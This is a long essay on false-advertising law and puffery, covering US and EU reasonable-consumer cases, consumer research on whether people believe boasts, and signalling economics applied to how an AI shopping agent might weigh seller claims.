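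The appeals court reversed, holding that reasonable consumers need not check the small print to discover that the front of a box is misleading, since they expect the ingredient list to confirm the front. Gerber had also called the snacks "nutritious". The judges thought the word might have been puffery on its own, but they declined to dismiss it as such because it added to the misleading impression the packaging gave as a whole.

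The original opinion in *Williams v. Gerber Products Co* (2008) included a sentence saying that the judges would not expect a busy parent walking through a grocery store to verify the claims on the front of the box. Later that year they deleted the sentence, in an order that accompanies the amended opinion, but did not change the ruling. The order gives no reason, though perhaps some judges disliked the implication that reasonable consumers are always in a hurry.

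The Ninth Circuit assumed a much better informed shopper in *Moore v. Trader Joe's Co* (2021). Trader Joe's sold "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey", and the plaintiffs' tests indicated that only 57.3 to 62.6 percent of it came from manuka flower nectar. Federal labelling guidance allows a producer to name honey after its chief floral source, so the name was accurate. The plaintiffs argued that "100%" was still misleading.

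The judges thought "100%" was ambiguous, because it could refer to the flower, the country or the fact that the jar contained only manuka honey. They gave three reasons why a reasonable buyer would reject the plaintiffs' reading. Buyers know that nobody can control where bees forage. The jar cost $13.99, while a jar with about 92 percent manuka nectar cost around $266. The label also carried the mark "10+", a low grade on a scale that runs from 5+ to 26+.

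The jar did not explain "10+". The court reasoned that people who buy manuka honey would routinely see such ratings and that, because the honey is a niche product, they take more care than a parent shopping for groceries. In *Ninth Circuit weighs in on the reasonable consumer*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggested that the court might expect shoppers to read advertising critically and even do some research.

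The Ninth Circuit's *McGinity v. The Procter & Gamble Co* (2023) reconciled the two decisions by holding that a seller can't rely on the back label to correct a plainly misleading front, but that the back can settle what an ambiguous front means. The court found the front of Pantene's "Nature Fusion" shampoo ambiguous. The phrase appeared in large capitals beside a picture of an avocado, but it did not state how much of the product was natural. The back label mentioned avocado oil and listed many synthetic ingredients.

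McGinity's lawyers had commissioned a survey of more than 400 people, who saw only the front label. About 75 percent thought the shampoo contained more natural than synthetic ingredients. When the researchers asked what "Nature Fusion" meant, 52.6 percent said the product had no synthetic ingredients, and 69.2 percent said it had both kinds. Those figures total 121.8 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth contradicted themselves. The judges took the survey as proof that the name was ambiguous, but gave it little weight because the respondents hadn't seen the back label.

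One objection to that reasoning is that the survey may have shown fairly well what people think when they pick up a bottle and don't turn it round, whereas the court asked what they would think with "the entire product in hand". In *Ambiguity in consumer protection cases is something different from ambiguity in Lanham Act cases* (2025), the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet describes the test as whether a reasonable consumer who cared about the fact would necessarily conclude that they needed to look at the back. The test depends on what a diligent person would see a need to do, which many actual shoppers may never do.

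Judges disagree about how to apply the reasonable consumer test. In *Husain v. Campbell Soup Company* (2025), a non-precedential Ninth Circuit decision, a man had bought "air fried" potato chips as a healthier snack, though the maker cooked them in oil first. The majority found the label not deceptive, pointing to the oil in the ingredient list, a description of the two cooking steps and a drawing of potato slices falling into bubbling liquid. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit finds air fried label not deceptive, affirms dismissal* reports that Judge Salvador Mendoza, dissenting, contrasted reasonable consumers with "judges parsing labels with technical precision".

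### Two rulings in April 2026

One Ninth Circuit panel heard two label cases on the same day in March 2026 and decided them a day apart in April. In *Panelli v. Target Corporation* (2026), a shopper had bought cotton sheets that Target sold as 800 thread count. He alleged that a laboratory had counted only 288 threads, and that nobody can make pure cotton sheets with a thread count of 600 or more. The trial judge used the second allegation against him, reasoning that if 800 was impossible, no reasonable consumer would have believed it.

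The appeals court reversed, reasoning that a thread count is a measurement, so the label was not ambiguous and a buyer had no need to look further. People know roughly how bees behave but not much about how textiles are made. California had pointed out in a supporting brief that, under the trial judge's rule, a shop could sell 288-thread sheets as 800 without liability but would be liable for calling them 500, because a thread count of 500 is possible.

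In DirecTV's case, greater exaggeration oddly gave the seller more protection. The ruling limits that result by treating an impossible claim as harmless exaggeration only if ordinary buyers can tell it is impossible. The court also quoted a California decision saying that a reasonable consumer need not be "wary or suspicious of advertising claims".

By contrast, the Ninth Circuit held in *Brown v. The Brita Products Co* (2026) that no reasonable consumer would expect a water filter as cheap as Brita's to remove hazardous contaminants or reduce them to levels that a laboratory could not detect. Nicholas Brown, who had paid about $15 for a pitcher and filter, said he had expected this and that Brita should have disclosed that the filter would not do it. Brita had written "reduces" rather than "removes", named five contaminants on the back of the package, and given more detail in data sheets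 that buyers could reach through a QR code. The judges called this information "readily accessible".

A shopper may take an 800 thread count at face value, but can't expect a lot from "Healthier, Great-Tasting Water" and then ignore the details. The two decisions are compatible, but under them the reasonable consumer trusts measurements while doubting general claims. An AI purchasing agent that copied this consumer would believe the seller's figure for battery life without proof.

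### The average consumer in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive assumes the average consumer is circumspect, which suggests somewhat more caution than California law requires. Behavioural research complicates this standard because it shows that careful and well-informed people also make predictable mistakes.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers loans and insurance together. According to the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2024), there was no cooling-off period between signing the two contracts, though the lender maintained it had made clear that the loan did not depend on the insurance. The Italian consumer authority asked for a seven-day gap. When the lender did not comply, the authority found its practice aggressive and therefore unfair. The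 concern was framing, people's tendency to change their preferences depending on how options are presented.

An Italian court asked whether the average consumer can have such biases. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a short summary of the ruling, the Court of Justice answered that the definition of the average consumer does not exclude them, but that the mere risk of a bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. A regulator therefore cannot rely on general psychological research alone and has to show that the bias is likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour in the circumstances of the case.

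The Court also did not return to protecting the credulous. Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, notes with approval that a practice is still not prohibited if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a "cautious update" of the benchmark, which seems right. The update matters for puffery in principle, because a bias can affect a choice without any false belief. Someone may know that "world-class" means nothing and still lean towards a product described that way. But the case concerned a sales procedure rather than a boast, and the directive's allowance for exaggerated statements still stands.

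Opinions differ on whether the benchmark needs more than this. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wants it updated, but according to a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, it needs no fundamental change. The present wording may be flexible enough if national courts applying *Compass Banca* accept general behavioural research together with the facts of a sale. If they demand a new experiment for every practice, regulators will seldom be able to use the ruling, and the case for changing the benchmark will be much stronger.

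### When everyone sees a different advertisement

Both standards developed for advertisements that many people saw in the same form. Judges could ask how the public, or a significant part of it, would understand a slogan on a pizza box. One argument for changing the standards is that personalised advertising has weakened the idea of a shared audience. If software writes or selects a different message for each person, each version may reach too few people to count as a significant part of the public.

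A seller can also choose who sees a claim. Suppose it shows "Silences a jet engine" only to people who have responded to extravagant claims before. The general public might laugh at the line but never sees it. Under the FTC's rule on targeted groups, judges would have to imagine a reasonable member of this audience, which is awkward when the members were picked for being too credulous. The EU rule on vulnerable groups fits better because it mentions credulity, but the same provision also protects ordinary exaggeration.

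The argument shows a problem of evidence more clearly than a gap in the law. Both systems already consider the people a seller targeted, and the seller's own records could show who they were. But rivals and regulators have to find an advertisement before they can challenge it, which is much harder when only one person saw it. Pizza Hut could collect Papa John's ads because anyone could see them.

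### Time, attention, memory and knowledge

The law's assumptions about buyers are scattered through these rulings, and some of them are only implicit.

The law assumes that a reasonable consumer spends little time on an advertisement. In one case cited in the FTC's 1983 statement, an expert testified that readers would typically spend a few seconds at most on the ads in dispute. Judges expect a buyer to spend longer when a vague label gives reason to look further. In Brita's case, they counted a data sheet behind a QR code as accessible, though opening one in a shop takes longer than reading a headline.

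The law also assumes that consumers' attention is limited and varies with the product. The FTC accepts that reasonable people may read a headline without reading the fine print. In *Moore*, the Ninth Circuit repeated another court's observation that shoppers take little care over cheap, everyday goods. It expected more care from buyers of manuka honey. A $79 pair of headphones probably falls between the two.

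Courts and regulators discuss memory less often. The FTC said it would look closely before bringing a case over an inexpensive product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because the seller wants them to come back. That incentive protects buyers only if they remember which brand disappointed them, and it offers little protection to someone who buys headphones every five years. In the Papa John's case, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit would not assume that customers carried one advertisement's message over to the next.

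The law assumes that a reasonable consumer has common sense and some familiarity with the kind of product, but no technical training. This person knows that bees wander and that a very low price suggests a lower grade, but not how manufacturers spin cotton or that there is more than one way to count threads. Judges often decide from their own experience what a reasonable consumer knows, before either side has produced evidence about what shoppers actually know.

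## Tests of whether people ignore puffery

A judge who writes that no reasonable buyer would rely on a boast is partly predicting how people behave. Marketing researchers have been testing that prediction since the 1970s, with little effect on the courts.

A shopper can fail to ignore a claim that headphones have "world-class sound" in at least three ways. She might believe that they probably sound excellent. She might doubt the claim while reading it, but a week later remember only that the headphones were supposed to be good. Or she might never believe it and still like the headphones slightly more. *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising* (Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn, 2019) criticizes official definitions of puffery in the UK and Australia for confusing the first of these with the third. The definitions describe claims that people don't take literally or seriously,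 which leaves open whether the claims affect what people buy.

### Whether people believe it

In 1980 Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll published a study of the claims in nationally distributed commercials. On average, respondents believed 39.6 percent of the puffs, according to the law professor David Hoffman's *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (2006), which reviews this research. Sixty-nine percent of respondents believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice." Respondents believed only 11 percent of the facts that the commercials implied but did not state.

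The first figure is evidence against the idea that people disregard puffery. But people can believe a puff without being misled by it. Many of those who agreed that the shampoo lathers nicely had presumably used it and could judge from experience.

A year later the same researchers compared puffs with factual claims. Respondents believed a medicine was "fast and gentle" about as often as they believed it was the brand children's doctors recommend most. Hoffman thinks this undercuts the common intuition that specific claims are more convincing than vague ones. It may just as well mean that people distrust factual claims in advertisements about as much as vague ones.

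Perry Haan and Cal Berkey tested in 2002 whether stronger boasts are harder to believe. They used a six-level scale devised by Ivan Preston, an advertising scholar, which runs from "best" through "better" and "good" down to purely subjective claims such as "There's a smile in every Hershey Bar." People found the purely subjective claim significantly less believable than the other five types, which they rated about equally. For those five, 39 to 41 percent of respondents called the claim believable or very believable, 27 to 34 percent called it unbelievable or very unbelievable, and the rest were in the middle. The average answer was close to neutral, so it is fair to say both that large numbers of people believe puffery and that most people don't.

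In Haan and Berkey's study, experience with the product was the strongest predictor of whether people believed a boast about it. Hoffman infers that puffery grows more distorting with exposure, which would make it harder for buyers to learn from their mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people who like a chocolate bar agree with advertisements that praise it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because a survey about belief doesn't show where the belief came from.

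An experiment that Jerry Olson and Philip Dover published in 1978 deals with that problem better. They overbrewed coffee until it was unusually bitter and told some people beforehand that it had "no bitterness". After tasting it, those people were significantly more likely to believe that the coffee wasn't bitter than people who drank it without seeing the claim. "No bitterness" is more specific than most puffery, but it is a claim about taste, which the FTC generally leaves alone. The usual reason is that buyers can judge taste for themselves, but in this experiment the claim changed how people judged it.

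### Liking a product without believing the boast

Elizabeth Cowley reported in 2006 that people could tell exaggerated claims from factual ones and rated them as less credible, yet thought better of the brand after reading them. Cowley proposed that understanding a sentence involves briefly accepting it, which affects what readers remember about the brand even if they then reject the claim. If that is right, a witness could truthfully testify that they didn't believe a claim and still have been influenced by it.

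A more recent experiment suggests the opposite for one kind of puffery. Stern and Callister (2020), in *Exploring Variations of Hyperbole and Puffery in Advertising*, had 597 people each rate one of 20 advertisements. They asked people how much they liked the ad, how good the product seemed, whether the ad was deceptive, whether they could recall the product's name and whether they meant to buy it. The study treated hyperbole and puffery as separate categories and compared both with ads that didn't exaggerate. Puffery made little or no difference on any of these measures. Hyperbole produced the highest ratings for liking, perceived quality, intention to buy and deceptiveness.

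The results challenge the law's assumption that nobody relies on obvious exaggeration. Vague praise had roughly no effect, while the ads that worked were closer to obvious exaggeration. However, each ad had only about 30 raters, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of puffery.

Weak average effects may also hide differences among readers. In the two experiments in *When Do Consumers Believe Puffery Claims?* (2014), puffery by itself generally had weak effects, but the effects depended significantly on brand familiarity and how often the claim was repeated. A judge would find it hard to determine either from the words on a package.

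*Puffery in advertisements* (Xu and Wyer, 2010) found that people's reactions to puffery also depended on how much they thought they knew compared with the ad's intended audience. The study used descriptions that sound important but tell the reader little, such as obscure scientific ingredients. In a professional magazine read mainly by experts, such descriptions generally made the ad more effective, presumably because readers assumed the descriptions meant something to somebody. In a popular magazine, they could make the ad less effective among people who considered themselves knowledgeable. Alison Jing Xu attributed this to a loss of trust among consumers who suspect the advertiser of manipulating them with useless information (University of Illinois, *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*).

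Xu and Wyer define puffery more broadly than the law does. If a face cream really contains the obscure ingredient, the claim that it does is true and checkable, though useless to the buyer. Much of the research has this problem, because psychologists pick claims that sound inflated or empty, and a court might classify some of them as factual.

### Paying more for "Lightning Fast"

Timmons and colleagues came closer to testing how people choose. They recruited a broadly representative sample of Irish adults, 367 of whom were broadband customers and passed the quality checks, and registered their main predictions in advance. Participants first chose among four fictional providers, two offering 24 megabits per second and two offering 100. At each speed, the more expensive provider used a technical-sounding phrase such as "Lightning Fast" or "Next Generation", and the cheaper one used ordinary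 puffery such as "Great Value". The advertisements stated the actual speeds.

Twenty-one percent of participants chose a provider when another offered the same speed for less. They had no good reason to think that "Lightning Fast" broadband was faster, because the screen showed the speed. Some may have known it was no faster and still taken the phrase, or the price, as a sign of better service.

The 21 percent doesn't measure the effect of the phrase, because no group saw the more expensive provider without a boast. We don't know how many people would have chosen it anyway, and careless participants would have picked it half the time. A second task did include such a comparison. Participants chose among four packages of rising speed and price, and the fastest carried a technical-sounding label, an ordinary marketing label or no label. The ordinary label led people to choose faster, more expensive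 packages than they did with no label. The technical label had no clear effect overall.

The technical label seems to have pushed people in opposite directions. Those who had chosen fast broadband in the first task moved towards more expensive packages when they saw it, while those who had chosen slow broadband moved towards cheaper ones. The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Xu and Wyer similarly found that the same words attracted some readers and put others off.

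One question in the final quiz asked which of four terms indicated the fastest service: Superfast, Lightning Speed, Ultrafast or Next Generation. The answer was Ultrafast, which means at least 300 megabits per second. The word is similar in tone to the others, so a shopper who had learned to ignore every boast would have missed the one term that set a definite minimum.

The choices in this experiment were still hypothetical. Participants received at least €9 whichever package they picked, and nobody had to use the broadband they chose. In laboratory studies generally, people read advertisements because a researcher asked them to, often for brands they have never heard of, and answer questions a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, they might not notice the boast, or they might see it every day for a year. They could also read reviews, ask a friend, or return the product. These differences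 could make the real effect of puffery smaller or larger than the effect measured in the laboratory.

### What happens when people spend money

Michael Thomas, a marketing professor, used Airbnb to study real purchases. Hosts often rewrite their descriptions while the flat stays the same, so he could compare bookings before and after the wording changed. Thomas had ChatGPT split the descriptions of more than 219,000 listings into separate claims and identify the puffery, then checked the method against court cases. The University of Missouri's *Why ‘charming’ matters* (2026) reports that adding a word such as "charming", "cozy" or "lovely" raised bookings by about 0.2 percent.

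The 0.2 percent gain from puffery is two extra bookings in a thousand, about the same as a host gained by adding an objective claim, such as a detail about an amenity or the location. If an effect that small means guests ignored puffery, then they ignored objective claims too. Perhaps no single phrase could have much effect, because guests on Airbnb can also see photographs, a map and other people's reviews.

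Thomas looked for signs of regret in the reviews and found none. This is only partly reassuring, because guests who chose a "charming" flat over a slightly better one with a plain description never stayed in the better one, so they would have nothing to complain about. The comparison over time also doesn't rule out every other explanation, since a host who rewrites a listing may replace the photographs or buy new curtains in the same week.

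The results from Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses, look very different. Chase Potter and Zhonghua Zhang analysed more than 2,100 listings that had sold, some of which used phrases like "fully automated" or "100% passive income". Listings with such claims sold faster but for much less, according to Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025).

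The boasts themselves may not have lowered the prices, because owners of weak businesses, or owners in a hurry, may have written more of them. This study compares different sellers, whereas the Airbnb study compared the same property before and after an edit. It provides little evidence about whether buyers believed the boasts.

The evidence as a whole is clearly against the claim that people disregard puffery altogether, but it also doesn't support the claim that puffery works reliably. Puffery sometimes has no detectable effect, and in the largest study of actual purchases the effect was tiny.

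### Preston, Hoffman and Tushnet

Preston spent much of his career arguing that the puffery doctrine was a mistake. By his account, which Tushnet summarises, it grew out of nineteenth-century fraud cases between individual buyers and sellers. Buyers couldn't sue over the seller's description of a horse or house they could easily have inspected, but they could sue if they had no way to check it. Later courts turned this into a different rule, that buyers treat certain kinds of statement as meaningless. Preston thought the new rule especially unsuitable for mass advertising, where people can investigate only a fraction of the claims.

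In a 1999 article, Preston accused the FTC of a "don't ask, don't tell" policy, according to UW–Madison's *Ad regulators ignore deceptive spots, professor charges* (1999). He meant that the agency didn't ask how consumers understood puffery, and advertisers, who often knew, had no reason to tell it. Preston believed there was ample evidence that consumers often find factual meaning in puffs. He wanted regulators to examine how each type of claim affects people and to stop the deceptive ones. He also objected that, under the existing rule, people were in effect advised not to listen to manufacturers, who know more about their products than anyone else.

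Hoffman reads the evidence similarly but doubts that regulators or judges could do what Preston wanted. He says courts try to protect purchases that don't rest on false facts and prevent those that do. He thinks this aim is coherent, but that courts are bad at predicting which boasts will make people infer something false. He compares puffery to a factory that makes useful goods but also pollutes. Most people breathe the smoke without harm, but a minority get ill, and the seller doesn't pay for the harm.

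His remedy is to presume that a puff implied false facts and that buyers relied on them. A seller could avoid liability by showing that it didn't intend to mislead, that most of the audience didn't rely on the puff, or that the puff implied nothing false. This would give sellers a reason to test their slogans before using them, which they can usually do more cheaply than a court can.

The obvious objection to the presumption is its cost to sellers. A bakery that wanted to call its bread "the best in town" might have to pay for a survey, or for legal advice on whether it needed one. Hoffman replies that warranty law is already stricter about puffery and sellers still puff. This is not very convincing, because warranty law also exempts a seller's opinion, as the Uniform Commercial Code states. The presumption would also be a large change to base on research in which people believed 11 percent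 of the implied facts.

Tushnet argues that the category of puffery is supposed to cover claims consumers ignore, but actually covers claims courts won't rule on. Once a judge calls a phrase puffery, courts normally exclude evidence about how consumers react to it, so they don't have to consider evidence that might refute the premise that consumers ignore it.

She points out that the FTC itself sometimes acts as though puffery works. In 1977 it ordered the sugar company C&H not to call its sugar superior to other granulated sugar without substantiation. In 1995 C&H asked for permission to use lines such as "C&H tastes best", because its competitors were free to make similar boasts and were benefiting. The FTC agreed. But if C&H needed puffery to compete, shoppers must have been responding to it. (Strictly, this shows that C&H and the FTC thought so. Companies do sometimes waste money on advertising.)

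The rules on endorsements are another example. Someone paid to promote a hair dye must disclose the payment even if they say only that the colour looks fabulous on them. The disclosure would be unnecessary if people gave such opinions no weight.

Vague words can also convey specific messages. When the FTC studied general environmental claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly", 61 percent of consumers understood them to mean that a product was made from recycled materials, 53 percent that it was biodegradable and 27 percent that it had no negative environmental impact. The agency advised companies not to make such claims without qualification, because they were unlikely to be able to substantiate every reasonable meaning. Tushnet thinks this is the right way to treat vagueness. The Eighth Circuit took roughly the opposite approach when it set aside the survey on "America's Favorite Pasta".

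Tushnet would keep the puffery doctrine but base it on whether a court can reliably evaluate a claim's truth, rather than on what consumers believe. Judges are qualified to decide the first question but mostly guess at the second. Obvious exaggeration would lose its separate exemption. If an insurer promised to save drivers a million dollars, the court would ask whether a substantial number of people expected to save a significant amount, and whether that expectation was false. "Silences a jet engine" could raise the same kind of question about noise on flights.

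Tushnet's approach would still need surveys in many cases, and surveys can be poor evidence. In the shampoo case, at least a fifth of the people asked about "Nature Fusion" may have contradicted themselves. She partly allows for this, because she would draw the line where consumers stop giving reliable answers.

If Tushnet is right, a finding that "world-class sound" is puffery means that no court will test the phrase, but the phrase may still influence people and the agent itself. The finding is also not evidence of how the headphones sound. An agent that assumed a claim couldn't influence it because the law calls the claim puffery would be making the mistake that Tushnet attributes to the courts.

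Courts can also label useful information as puffery. In a 2008 case about a Mitsubishi television, a court treated "1080p", a standard for picture resolution, as puffery because the buyer didn't know what it meant. Tushnet replies that people don't need to understand how a statin works to be harmed by a fake one. An agent that followed the court would have discarded one of the more informative items in the listing.

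### The case for keeping the doctrine

Defenders of the puffery rule often appeal to common sense. In 1995 the commissioners responsible for the Uniform Commercial Code were considering a change that would have made it easier to sue over puffery. Donald Boudreaux, writing for the Mises Institute, objected that puffs are claims "no one out of diapers takes literally", like the idea that polar bears enjoy Coca-Cola, and that the change would expose nearly every American firm to costly litigation. He was surely right that people don't take the polar bear claim literally, but most people in the 1980 study believed the claim "Lathers nice". His point about litigation is stronger because it doesn't depend on everyone being sceptical.

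Some economists add that the market punishes sellers who exaggerate and that regulation makes buyers careless. They argue that people stay on their guard if they know sellers can exaggerate freely, but feel falsely confident if the government seems to police every slogan. Hoffman doubts this, since publicity about prosecutions might make people more alert, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The evidence that the market punishes exaggeration is mixed. In an experiment with ballpoint pens, people whose pen was worse than the advertisement had led them to expect thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. In another experiment, people judged a product less negatively after its qualities were overstated than after they were described realistically. The coffee drinkers didn't fully notice the bitterness, and a seller can't lose its reputation with customers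 who don't realise the product fell short.

A better defence is that puffery does influence people, but influencing them isn't the same as deceiving them. Attractive photographs and pleasant shops also influence people, and hardly anyone thinks a judge should ban them. False advertising law is about false beliefs. The readers in Cowley's study came to like a brand more, which isn't a belief a court could test, and the guests in Thomas's showed no sign of being misled about their flats.

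On this view, the studies of implied facts matter more than the studies of influence. Tushnet says that almost any court would act if 25 percent of consumers were deceived, after subtracting those who would have been confused anyway. The 11 percent average in Rotfeld and Rotzoll's study is well below that. The figures for "eco-friendly" are mostly far above it, and the FTC did intervene in that case. This suggests exempting puffery in general, except for words that research shows carry a specific and false message. That is less than Preston or Hoffman asked for and fairly close to Tushnet's position.

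Economists disagree about whether the exempted boasts help buyers. *Persuasive Puffery* sets out a model in which buyers can learn something from unverified boasts, while *Puffery as Occlusion* (Bao, Dukes and Xiao, 2026) treats puffery as noise that discourages people from looking further. The defence doesn't depend on the answer, since a court can decline to rule on a statement without deciding whether it helps buyers. But judges who adopted that defence would have to stop writing that no reasonable buyer relies on puffery.

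## What an uncheckable boast can tell a rational buyer

When a seller advertises headphones with "world-class sound", judges ask whether a reasonable buyer would rely on the phrase. It is more useful for a buyer to ask what kind of seller uses it. If sellers of good headphones use it more often than sellers of poor ones, the phrase is a small reason to think better of the product, even though nobody can say exactly what it means.

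The likelihood ratio measures how much a buyer can learn about quality from a seller's statement. It is the share of good sellers who make the statement divided by the share of poor sellers who make it. A rational buyer starts with some odds that a product is good and multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the buyer learns nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal "neutral".

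Suppose a website lists headphones from 100 good sellers and 100 poor ones, and an agent can't tell them apart. Ninety of the good sellers and 80 of the poor ones write "world-class". Of those 170 sellers, 90 are good, so the phrase raises the chance that a seller is good from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

A tested figure for battery life is much more informative. If 70 of the good sellers and 10 of the poor ones publish one, then 70 of the 80 listings with a figure, or 87.5 percent, are good. A buyer can also learn from a missing figure. The other 30 good sellers and 90 poor ones don't publish one, so a listing without a figure has only a 25 percent chance of being good.

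The last two rows of the table combine the boast with the presence or absence of a published figure. The two signals are assumed to be independent within each group of sellers, meaning that good sellers who publish a figure boast as often as good sellers who don't, and the same is true among poor sellers.

| What the listing contains | Good sellers (of 100) | Poor sellers (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the product is good |
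|---|---|---|---|---|
| "World-class" | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 53% |
| A tested figure | 70 | 10 | 7 | 87.5% |
| No tested figure | 30 | 90 | 0.33 | 25% |
| "World-class" and a tested figure | 63 | 8 | 7.9 | 89% |
| "World-class" and no tested figure | 27 | 72 | 0.375 | 27% |

A listing with a boast and no figure therefore leaves the agent much less confident that the seller is good than it was before reading the listing. These numbers are illustrative, but a shopping service that knew which products customers returned could replace them with real counts. The results also depend on how many sellers are good to begin with. If only one in five were, the boast would raise the chance that a seller is good from 20 to 22 percent, and the tested figure would raise it to 64 percent.

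In the same example, only 10 good sellers and 20 poor ones leave out "world-class", so a listing without the phrase has a 33 percent chance of being good, compared with 53 percent for a listing with it. An agent that ignored the phrase would lose that information.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a seller with no test results may rely more on adjectives. Suppose that, among sellers without a figure, 80 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the poor ones boast. A boast then lowers the chance that the seller is good from 25 to 24 percent. An agent would then be right to count the boast against a product, but only when the listing has no figure.

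Some evidence of this pattern comes from eBay. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, in *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?*, studied sellers who promised in 2005 and 2006 to give money to charity. Sellers whose promises buyers couldn't verify had lower quality ratings than sellers whose promises they could. But a promise to donate is a factual claim and has nothing to do with the product. The comparison also doesn't show that sellers who made unverifiable promises were worse than sellers who promised nothing.

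### Why a missing figure can count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain what a buyer can infer from a seller's silence. The box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and lying is impossible, though the seller may be vague or say nothing. If the box has no label, a rational buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer reads "at least six" as exactly six. The seller can foresee this and does best by stating the true number.

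Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who sells to the buyer only once. Competition would make the result easier to reach, since good sellers would publish their figures to stand out from poor ones.

Milgrom reached essentially the same conclusion in a model where a salesman knows several facts about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. A buyer told that a battery "meets or exceeds" 30 hours, for example, would infer that it probably doesn't exceed 30 by much. The salesman's best response to this skepticism is to disclose everything.

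These results depend on strong assumptions: disclosure and checking cost nothing, the buyer knows that the seller has the information, and the buyer can detect that something is missing. Grossman says the result fails if disclosure is costly. Laboratory tests cost money, and a small company with excellent headphones may not have paid for one, which is why 30 good sellers in the example are silent. An agent that applied extreme scepticism to every missing number would reject all 30.

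An agent also has to know which numbers to expect. Makers of wireless headphones normally know the battery life, so a listing that omits it is suspicious. "World-class sound" has no accepted score, so a seller who makes that claim without a number isn't hiding one.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Software can read a long specification sheet in full, so a seller who gives an agent only four flattering numbers can't excuse leaving out the rest by saying the buyer lacks time to read them.

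But the length of a listing is a poor guide to quality. *The advertising mix for a search good* (2012) models advertisers who try to interest consumers enough to find out more. In the model, lower-quality firms have to provide more information to do this, so a short listing may come from a good seller. An agent would do better to check for the figures that matter to its user than to reward detail in general.

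Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" isn't specific enough. He argues that where checking is free, buyers will assume that a seller who won't guarantee a statement is lying, and will treat the statement as if the seller had said nothing. On this view, an agent should give puffery no weight and pay attention to the missing evidence.

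Grossman's answer for qualities that are too hard to describe or measure is a warranty. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a company has built a car, but can easily tell when it breaks down. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one. Headphone sellers could similarly offer a refund to anyone who dislikes the sound. If an ad says "World-class sound, or your money back within 60 days," an agent can use the refund promise, and "world-class sound" adds very little to it.

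Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. He noted that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold burglar alarms. His main model assumes buyers can't affect whether the product fails, but real buyers can be careless, and some would use the headphones on holiday and then return them. Because of this, even a seller of good headphones might not offer generous refunds, so the lack of them is weaker evidence of poor quality than the model implies.

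### What a lie costs the seller

Both models rule out lying. Milgrom mentions that a product demonstration or truth-in-advertising laws might make this assumption realistic. A shopping agent can't listen to the headphones, so it depends heavily on the law, or on some other penalty for false statements.

A seller who thinks only about money will lie when the gain is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose falsely claiming 30 hours of battery life would bring the seller of a poor battery an extra $20,000 in profit. With a 10 percent chance of being caught and a penalty of $500,000, the lie costs $50,000 on average, so the seller doesn't tell it. If the chance of being caught falls to 2 percent, the average cost falls to $10,000 and the lie becomes profitable.

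A seller of good headphones with a real 30-hour battery can publish the figure without this risk. That difference in risk makes the figure informative, with a likelihood ratio that can be as high as 7, because it deters most sellers of poor headphones from making the same claim.

The law doesn't penalize puffery, so any gain is enough to make it worthwhile, and a poor seller can write "world-class" as safely as a good one. This is the main reason to expect a ratio near 1, meaning that good and poor sellers boast about equally often. It follows from the legal line between boast and fact rather than from the words themselves. Customers may punish a disappointing product with bad reviews, but they would probably do that whether or not the seller had boasted.

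Lax enforcement quickly weakens this argument. If 35 of the 100 poor sellers publish a false or careless figure instead of 10, the chance that a listing with a figure is good drops from 87.5 to 67 percent. If 70 do, the agent can learn nothing from whether a listing has a figure, because 70 sellers of each kind publish one and 30 don't. A checkable claim that nobody checks can become as uninformative as a boast, and an agent that still believed it would be easier to exploit than one that ignored it.

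*Persuasive Puffery* notes that where verification is difficult, buyers may be so sceptical that they treat even objective information as puffery. An agent would be right to do so with some sellers. The same "30 hours" claim deserves more weight from a large manufacturer with a brand and assets in the buyer's country than from an anonymous marketplace seller. Simulated markets with and without liability partly test how AI sellers and buyers respond to the incentives liability creates.

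More liability isn't always better for buyers. Grossman warned that when the law forces sellers to disclose, those who fear lawsuits over omissions will disclose so much irrelevant material that the disclosures no longer reveal quality. An agent can easily read all of it, but it still has to work out which parts matter. A rule against false statements doesn't create the same problem.

### Spending money as a signal

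In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson proposed that advertising can inform buyers without saying anything specific. For example, when a company pays a celebrity to drink its coffee on television, the commercial contains no facts about the coffee, but everyone can see that it was expensive. Linnemer (2008), in *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases*, compares this kind of advertising to burning money in public.

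The usual explanation depends on repeat purchases. Suppose the campaign costs $10 for each new customer and a bag of coffee earns $6. If the coffee is good, customers buy three bags on average and the company earns $18, for a profit of $8. If it is bad, they buy one bag and the company loses $4. Only a company with good coffee profits from the campaign, so a rational buyer can infer quality from the expense, almost regardless of the slogan.

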